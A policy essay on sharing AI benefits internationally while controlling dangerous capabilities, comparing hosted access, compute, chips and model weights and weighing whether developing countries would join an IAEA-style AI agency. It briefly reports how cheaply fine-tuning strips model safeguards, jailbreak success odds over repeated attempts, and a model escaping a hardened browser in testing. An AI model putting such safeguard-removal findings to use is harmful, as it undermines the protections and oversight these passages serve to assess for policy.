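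**Money** transfers no technical capability by itself, and the recipient can spend it on vaccines or roads as easily as on AI. One source could be a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, though in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. A grant can still help pay for AI indirectly, because money for schools may free some of the government's own budget for chips. A monitor can follow the grant more easily than the money it frees. The giver can stop future payments but usually can't recover money it has already paid.

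**Finished applications** do one job, such as spotting a disease outbreak in health records or advising farmers. Dennis and colleagues think these raise fewer concerns about misuse than general-purpose systems, and that governments could start sharing them immediately. But Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little computing power. A tool for designing biological molecules, for example, might help both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. An agency would have to check what each application can do, as the IAEA should for a hot cell.

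**Training people** gives them skills that nobody can take back. A course on using AI in a clinic carries little risk, but one on building large models teaches more that a weapons programme could use. Trainees may also leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, which recalls Hymans's argument about nuclear scientists who move abroad. Those who stay need chips and data to use their skills, so training alone may do little good or harm.

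With **hosted access**, the provider keeps the model on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. Researchers call this "structured access" when the provider also limits what users can do or change. The provider can see requests, filter them and close accounts. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Cost can also be a barrier, since a $20 monthly subscription in early 2025 came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But companies already offer free versions of some advanced models in most countries, so an agency would have to offer something better to have any leverage.

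**Computing time** lets developers use remote chips to build their own systems, perhaps in a language that large companies neglect. The provider can increase, reduce or end the supply, but a developer who has finished training a model can take it elsewhere, so ending the supply then would stop only later projects. Cloud companies could classify users' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. However, Sastry and colleagues think that, with current techniques, countries would probably find such monitoring unacceptably intrusive.

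**Chips** give the recipient more independence, provided it also has electricity, engineers and data. The provider can't easily get them back, although they go out of date. An agency might record where the chips are, but that wouldn't show what they are doing. Dennis and colleagues say that remote controls like those Belfield describes would need substantial research first.

Downloadable weights give recipients the model itself, which they can adapt and can run without the provider's permission. Nobody can recall the copies or reliably observe their use. The danger of spreading harmful capabilities this way depends almost entirely on what the model can do, so publishing the weights of a modest translation model is far less risky than publishing those of a system that can attack well-defended computers.

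The table lists the forms roughly from safest to riskiest. Nobody has measured these risks, so the order is a judgement, and details such as the size of a gift could change it.

| Form of help | Spillover | Revocability | Value to the recipient | What a monitor can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low and indirect | Future payments only | Flexible, but doesn't provide AI directly | Payments, though not the spending they free up |
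| Finished applications | Usually low | High if hosted, low if installed | High for one task | Use, if hosted |
| Training people | Low for users, higher for developers | None afterwards | Lasting if trainees stay | Courses, but rarely later careers |
| Hosted access | Moderate, depending on filters | High | High with good internet | Accounts and requests |
| Computing time | Higher for large amounts | High, except for models already trained | High for skilled developers | Quantity, and perhaps purpose |
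| Chips | High in large numbers | Low, though they age | High with power and staff | Perhaps location |
| Frontier model weights | Very high if the model is dangerous | None | High with suitable hardware | Almost nothing |

Each form of sharing also affects how useful the others are. A country needs engineers to make much use of computing time, and training them is more useful if the country also has chips. Published weights weaken the threat of cutting off hosted access, because a country that can download a similar model would lose little. An agency that relied on that threat would therefore need to know what its members could get elsewhere.

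### A health ministry with hosted access or weights

Suppose a health ministry wants a general-purpose model to help nurses at 2,000 rural clinics decide which patients need a hospital. The nurses see 2 million patients a month, and each consultation uses 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of questions and 1,000 of answers. Dennis and colleagues give an early-2025 price for one leading model of about $18 for a million tokens of questions plus a million of answers, so hosted access would cost the ministry about $36,000 a month.

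With hosted access, each nurse's question goes to the provider's data centre. Software there can check the question, pass it to the model and check the answer before the nurse sees it. If somebody uses a clinic's account to ask for help making a nerve agent, the provider can refuse, identify the account and suspend it. If the model gives bad advice about malaria, the provider can correct the model for every clinic at once.

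These controls depend on how much the provider lets customers change. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken the safeguards of a hosted model by retraining it on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Because the model is hosted, the provider can respond by checking customers' training examples or withdrawing the service, but hosting alone does not ensure that it will.

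If the ministry gets the weights instead, it can run the model on servers in the capital. Patient records then stay in the country, and local engineers can adapt the model to local languages. The service can continue even if the foreign company goes out of business or changes its terms. But an employee could copy the weights and sell them. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and the original provider would probably never know. Because the provider can't take the weights back, their revocability would be zero in the earlier model of a state's decision to stay.

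The ministry has good reason to worry about hosted access, too. After a few years it may have reorganised its hospitals around the model's advice. The provider's government could then threaten to cut off the service unless the ministry's government gives way in a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of coercion. The ability to cut off a dangerous user can also be used to coerce a harmless one, and no technical design can ensure that a provider uses it only for good reasons.

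A contract could limit the damage by requiring notice, published reasons and an appeal to independent judges, except in an emergency. An agency could also hold a reserve of hosted access for countries whose suppliers had cut them off for political reasons, much as the IAEA's fuel bank holds uranium. The ministry might keep a smaller downloaded model as a backup. This would weaken the threat of withdrawal, but that seems acceptable for a service that handles ordinary referrals, because the clinics need reliability more than they need the most powerful model.

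### Graded access to GPT-6 Astra

A provider can also give different users different amounts of access to the same model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

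OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit access to its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get those functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, the defenders' level of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers riskier. Other software monitors for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model.

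When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the calculation ignores OpenAI's other filters, but it shows why the provider needs to be able to notice repeated attempts and close the account, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights.

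OpenAI expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate users' work too, including cyber defence. By November, some security researchers were complaining that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI was also offering a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, which lets them test defences by simulating attacks.

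OpenAI also chooses who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access to Astra included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among those with access to its cyber models or tools. Since the post is about allies, the list doesn't show that OpenAI has excluded everyone else. But unlike a member of the IAEA, a government that OpenAI leaves out has no board to appeal to.

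Afina and Lewis suggested in 2023 that AI regulation should copy the staged approval of medicines, with audits and risk assessments along the way. OpenAI's release is staged, but the company set the danger threshold, ran many of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. An international agency could use the same technical arrangement and have independent testers make those decisions. It might also reserve places for defenders in countries that can't afford access or have no close ties to the United States.

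Some of the benefit can reach countries that never get access to the model. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer released fixes. Anyone who installs them is safer, in any country. The Vanguard USA relays a report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching Linux, an operating system used worldwide, and preparing patches for 948 potential problems. A published patch can show attackers where the old flaw was, so countries that are slow to update may need help installing it. Even so, sharing the repairs is much safer than sharing a tool that can also carry out attacks.

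### The case for downloadable weights

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting downloadable models may make the world less safe. Most countries can't train advanced models. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips commonly used for AI. A government elsewhere can send its data to foreign companies or run a smaller downloaded model on ordinary servers. If it can't download models, it becomes more dependent on those companies.

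He also thinks that restrictions move risky activity out of sight. People who can't get a model openly may use a smuggled chip, an unapproved service or a provider in a country with weaker rules. He cites the smuggling case and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. He would prefer to publish weights but build safeguards into the chips that run them. For example, a chip could produce a secure record of large training jobs or limit work that nobody has verified.

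The evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but restrictions may still reduce the danger. An office worker's use of a banned chatbot to write a report is weak evidence about whether a terrorist could get a model that designs weapons. Some people will give up or settle for a weaker model. A restriction that delays most attackers by a year may be worthwhile if defenders use the year to fix their systems, even though it makes a few attackers harder to detect.

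Safeguards in the chips can't yet replace restrictions on the weights. Gomes recognises that older hardware would be a problem during the transition, and that people can now run compressed models on consumer computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. A person with a stolen or published model could use a machine without the safeguard. Until most of the hardware that can run a dangerous model has the safeguard, publishing such a model means relying on a protection that many users' machines lack.

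Timing also favours caution, because a company that withholds weights can still publish them later, but publication is irreversible. This argument is weaker for models that add little to what anyone can already download. Restricting those would deprive the health ministry of its backup without hindering an attacker much. A reasonable policy would be to withhold the weights of models with new and severe capabilities, and release them if independent tests show that defences have caught up. Some capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, might never pass such a test.

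### An AI equivalent of withholding enrichment

The closest AI equivalent of the IAEA's policy on enrichment and reprocessing would be to share finished applications and filtered access to models, while withholding the weights of the most dangerous models, unfiltered access to them, and the large computing clusters that could train more. A ministry could then use a powerful model without being able to change it freely or pass it on, much as a country can run a reactor on imported fuel.

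The comparison with low-enriched reactor fuel is limited because the fuel needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a filtered model may already contain the dangerous ability, which the filter only makes harder to reach. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers might share systems without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be difficult and think it could greatly reduce the benefit to recipients. In cyber defence, removing the dangerous capabilities while keeping the useful ones may be close to impossible, since a defender has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker needs to find the same flaw.

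Access to an AI capability would often have to depend on who is asking and why. A national cyber agency might get help from a model that an anonymous customer could not. The IAEA mostly avoids such judgements by refusing everyone the same few technologies, and it has struggled when it has to decide whether a particular country deserves a particular project. An AI agency would face that problem much more often, and a government it considered untrustworthy would resent that judgement as well as the technical restriction.

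Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that AI's benefits can be perfectly separated from its dangerous capabilities. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises involved opposing views about where peaceful use ended, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Iran's enrichment plants have a civilian explanation, as did the reactor Canada supplied to India.

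An AI agency would also need to update its list of restricted capabilities often. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their controls on chips at least once a year, because a rule can quickly become too loose or too strict. Restrictions on models can go out of date in the same way. Withholding a capability from a health ministry protects nobody once anyone can download it, and a new model may suddenly make a harmless service dangerous. The agency would need testers to examine each major model before members received it, and the authority to delay access when the testers found something they didn't understand.

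## Would countries without advanced AI accept such a body?

An AI agency that tests models and sometimes delays access to them would need the consent of countries that did not help build them. Whether they agreed would depend partly on what they had to give up, which varies greatly between countries.

### Who lacks what

Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as other countries whose companies were trying to build it. The United States already has most of the world's large-scale AI computing power, and new construction is unlikely to change that soon. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity was under construction in September 2025, about 75 per cent of it in the United States, leaving less than 6 gigawatts for the rest of the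 world, including China.

The gap in AI use is smaller. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the rich industrialised countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. In the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the figure was 15.4 per cent. An earlier report by Microsoft (2026) put the figures for the first half of 2025 at 22.9 and 13.1 per cent and described a widening divide. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the number of users per head rose by about 20 per cent in the North and 18 per cent in the South, so in relative terms the South fell only slightly further behind. Microsoft estimates these figures from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they are less certain for Russia,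 Iran and parts of China.

A country can use a lot of AI without leading its development. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in AI use, at 70.1 per cent, while the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 per cent. South Africa reached 23.1 per cent, according to IT-Online. But nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computer they would need to use AI at all, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, also use AI less than their income and internet access would predict, and cheaper access to an English-language model would do little for them.

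Middle powers such as France, Canada, South Korea and India are in a different position because they could build some advanced AI themselves. In a memo presented by the Paris Peace Forum, research institutes in Canada, Britain and France argue that such countries could still afford to train frontier models if they pooled their resources, but that "the window is closing". They cite more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the talent available, because it includes people who moved to California long ago.

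Malawi would give up almost nothing by promising not to train dangerous models, since it could not train one anyway, while India or France would give up a real option. But a control body needs the consent of middle powers like India and France more urgently, because if one of them refused, a large data centre could be left outside the rules.

### What governments ask for

In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collected statements from 11 governments. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a UN fund for building AI skills and capacity. India's foreign minister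 defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules.

Groups of countries have made similar demands:

- The Group of 77, in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), complains of inequitable financial and technological systems and wants developing countries to have more voice in UN reforms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has stressed how much the proposed AI fund needs the group's support, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026).
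- The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024 that emphasises African data, skills, infrastructure and investment.
- Saudi Arabia, speaking at the UN for the Arab Group, asked for training and technology transfer, and for respect for each state's right to make its own AI policy.
- Brazil, India and South Africa joined China, Russia and others in calling for more representative global governance in the *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026).

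A paper for T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised Brazil during its 2024 G20 presidency, proposed a G20 agreement on computing power to reduce unilateral decisions about AI. The proposal was advice to the Brazilian government, not government policy.

| Demand | Who has made it | What an AI agency could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Bangladesh | Subsidised use of models, computing time |
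| Money | DR Congo, the G77 | Grants from a fund with a reliable income |
| Skills | Bangladesh, the African Union, the Arab Group | Courses, fellowships, help for regulators |
| Local control | India, the Arab Group | Freedom to build and adapt models within agreed limits |
| A vote | Barbados, South Africa, the G77 | Seats and votes where members decide the rules |

An aid programme like the IAEA's could meet much of the demand for skills and some of the demand for money. It would do less for a government that wants control or a vote. These demands can conflict with the agency's job of policing AI. In September, the United States and a group of 30 small and medium-sized countries agreed that every country has the right to develop AI capabilities in its own way, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *环球治理组织与美国讨论各国AI能力建设*. An agency that limited who could train a frontier model would have to explain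 how the limit was compatible with that right.

Developing countries disagree about how much to control AI. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI preemptively. Aid might persuade a government that thinks controls are unfair, but it is less likely to persuade one that thinks they are unnecessary.

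### The case for a bargain

Researchers linked to Oxford have tried to combine benefits and controls in one plan. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want AI's gains shared fairly, but only "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer and capacity-building
- nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities

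Dennis and colleagues explain how such a package could win consent. Every country may be safer if all of them follow common AI standards, but each has a reason to let the others carry the burden. A country with a young AI industry may also fear that the standards will stunt it. If the leading countries offer access to AI only to those that accept the standards, countries have more to lose by staying out. The leading countries gain too, because a company that wants to avoid the rules has fewer places to go.

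Some sharing also protects the giver. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because a satellite collision could harm everyone. Help with cyber defence might work the same way. Recipients can trust such help more easily than charity, because the giver has its own reason to continue.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes suggestions from participants in an Oxford workshop about what poorer countries might receive. India, which already runs a public digital payments system, could host multilingual models on its supercomputers, give partner countries computing credits and train their developers. Companies could pool AI patents, as drug companies have done for some medicines. Countries could also form coalitions around a shared need, such as computing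 power or reliable electricity, instead of dividing into North and South.

The workshop's plan also reveals a conflict between the pillars. It calls for governments to commit to downloadable models, but the nonproliferation pillar requires withholding the most dangerous ones. The two are compatible for the small, efficient models that participants mostly had in mind, but not for dangerous frontier models.

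*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international organisation for advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work elsewhere. It argues that countries would join for the economic benefits and greater safety even if they could not see the organisation's research. That may be right, but the paper does not test how governments would respond. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since assistance helped bring countries into the IAEA but did much less to persuade them to accept stricter inspection.

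### Why a government might still refuse

A government may doubt that the benefits will last. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI country could break its promise to share them, leaving a recipient that had planned around the help worse off than if none had been offered. Climate finance offers an analogy, though not direct evidence about AI. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide money but doesn't set an amount for each one. At climate talks in November 2026, the G77 was still complaining that the money was insufficient and hard to get (Raman 2026, *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*). A legal duty to share AI's benefits might disappoint recipients in the same way unless it specified what each country owed.

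Sharing may also make a country more dependent. A supplier could require a recipient to use only the supplier's cloud service, or forbid the recipient to develop a competing model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes countries adopting systems that foreign companies designed for other societies and trained mostly on Western data, while those companies crowd out local ones. Grants avoid some of these problems, but Dennis and colleagues point out that money may not satisfy a country that wants to take part in developing AI.

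*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that earlier bargains offer little reassurance. Developing countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually not received the resulting products in return. The UN promised that space exploration would benefit all humankind, yet most of these countries still have little space technology of their own. Both cases are only analogies, though, and AI services are much easier to deliver across borders than rockets. Wiaterek also worked on the Oxford framework, so this warning about how benefit sharing could go wrong comes from a supporter.

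Another objection is that controls could protect the countries and companies already in the lead. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but said, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If an agreement stopped everyone from training a model more powerful than today's best, an American company would keep the model it has, while an Indian company might never be allowed to catch up. The NPT created a similar inequality between countries with and without the bomb. An AI agreement could reduce the inequality in AI by letting latecomers train models up to the limit, under inspection, and by giving them access to existing models.

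Finally, many governments seem to care as much about who decides as about what they receive. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping. A similar dispute arose at the November climate talks. They ran two days over largely because the G77 wanted a dedicated body to oversee a programme for workers and communities affected by the move away from fossil fuels, while developed countries preferred to use existing bodies (Kung, 2026, *Just Transition Mechanism operationalised through phased approach*). The two sides agreed to start the programme and settle how to run it later.

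A vote alone isn't enough. Organisers of an event at Duke Deep Tech concluded that poorer countries also need computing power to take a meaningful part in building and overseeing AI. If nobody in a delegate's country can test a model, the delegate has to rely on somebody else's judgement when voting on its safety.

### What votes and signatures show

Governments have readily supported general statements about AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Later that year the General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In February 2026 it appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. These votes suggest broad support for a UN role, but none required a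 country to admit an inspector or give up a project.

Agreement is harder when a rule might affect a country's own plans. In 2023 the UN voted on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* recounts that five countries, including India and Russia, opposed it and eight, including China, abstained. Brazil supports a ban on such weapons. So India and Brazil, two developing countries that make similar demands for a greater say, disagree about what to control.

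Norway and Finland's call to control frontier AI had the support of 22 leaders when it was launched, while 29 countries have signed up to China's AI cooperation organisation. These figures are weak evidence of whether governments prefer controls or benefits, because the numbers are close and a country can support both initiatives. Neither initiative required a government to accept inspection in exchange for help, so the claim that benefits would make AI controls acceptable still rests mainly on analogy. Researchers could test it more directly by showing officials draft agreements with randomly varied aid, voting rights and inspections, and asking which they would recommend. Officials' answers might not match what their governments later did, but they would show which terms mattered most to the officials.

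### Three possible charters

The proposals suggest three simplified charters for an AI agency, which differ in how firmly they promise benefits.

A controls-only charter might resemble the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a halt to dangerous advances, while people could keep using current, safe AI. The halt would be demanding for the leading countries because it would apply to their own companies. Poorer countries would gain some protection without a new aid programme.

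A charter with voluntary aid could use the wording of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Its Article VII would oblige members to cooperate "in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits globally, but sets no amount, deadline or penalty. Voluntary sums can be small. In 2024 a US-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI access and skills in developing countries, which would be about $750,000 per country if split equally among the G77's 134 members.

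The third charter would guarantee more, with compulsory contributions, assured access and voting rights. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks could set up AI funds. Members of the agency could pay into such a fund on a fixed scale.

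| Charter | Who would gain | Who might refuse | What leading AI states would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | Everyone, if it reduces the danger; leading states keep their head start | Middle powers with their own plans, and governments that doubt the danger | Freedom to train more powerful models, and some secrecy |
| Controls with voluntary aid | Small countries with willing donors | Middle powers, and governments that distrust donors' promises | The same, plus money they can stop paying |
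| Controls with assessed funding, guaranteed access and votes | Countries without the technology, and middle powers that value a say | Leading states, their AI companies and governments opposed to regulation | The same, plus the power to cut off customers alone and to set the rules alone |

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why small countries and middle powers might choose differently. Suppose AI access through the agency is worth 10 units to a country and a vote is worth 2. A small country with no large computing capacity loses 1 unit by accepting controls, while a middle power that has to shelve a national project loses 7. The calculation leaves out the gain in safety because a country would get most of that whether or not it joined.

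Under the controls-only charter, the small country loses 1 unit and the middle power loses 7. Voluntary aid with an even chance of arriving is worth 5, so the small country gains 4 and the middle power still loses 2. Guaranteed access with a 90 per cent chance of arriving is worth 9. The vote brings the total to 11, so the middle power gains 4. But if another supplier offers access worth 6 without any controls, the agency's access adds only 4 if it arrives. The guaranteed charter is then worth 5.6 to the middle power, less than the 7 it loses from the controls, so it stays out.

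Countries without the technology have some power to bargain for the stronger charter. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. The Congolese prime minister has linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the main producer. But this power is uneven. Malawi has neither a huge market nor much cobalt, so it might have to rely on larger countries to negotiate for it.

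Money would probably be the easiest concession for the leading states. If the agency had a budget of $500 million a year and used the UN's scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent, or $110 million, less than many single data centres cost. Letting other countries help decide when a customer loses access would be a larger concession. A supplier could no longer cut off a country over a trade dispute, but a group of friendly governments might protect a member that had broken the rules. The agency could require a majority of both leading AI states and other members, as the ozone fund requires majorities of both developed and developing countries. Neither side could then impose a decision on the other, but penalties would be easier to block.

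For now, the United States may be harder to persuade than most countries without frontier AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that AI's dangers were vastly overblown. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits on its own companies, whichever charter other countries prefer.
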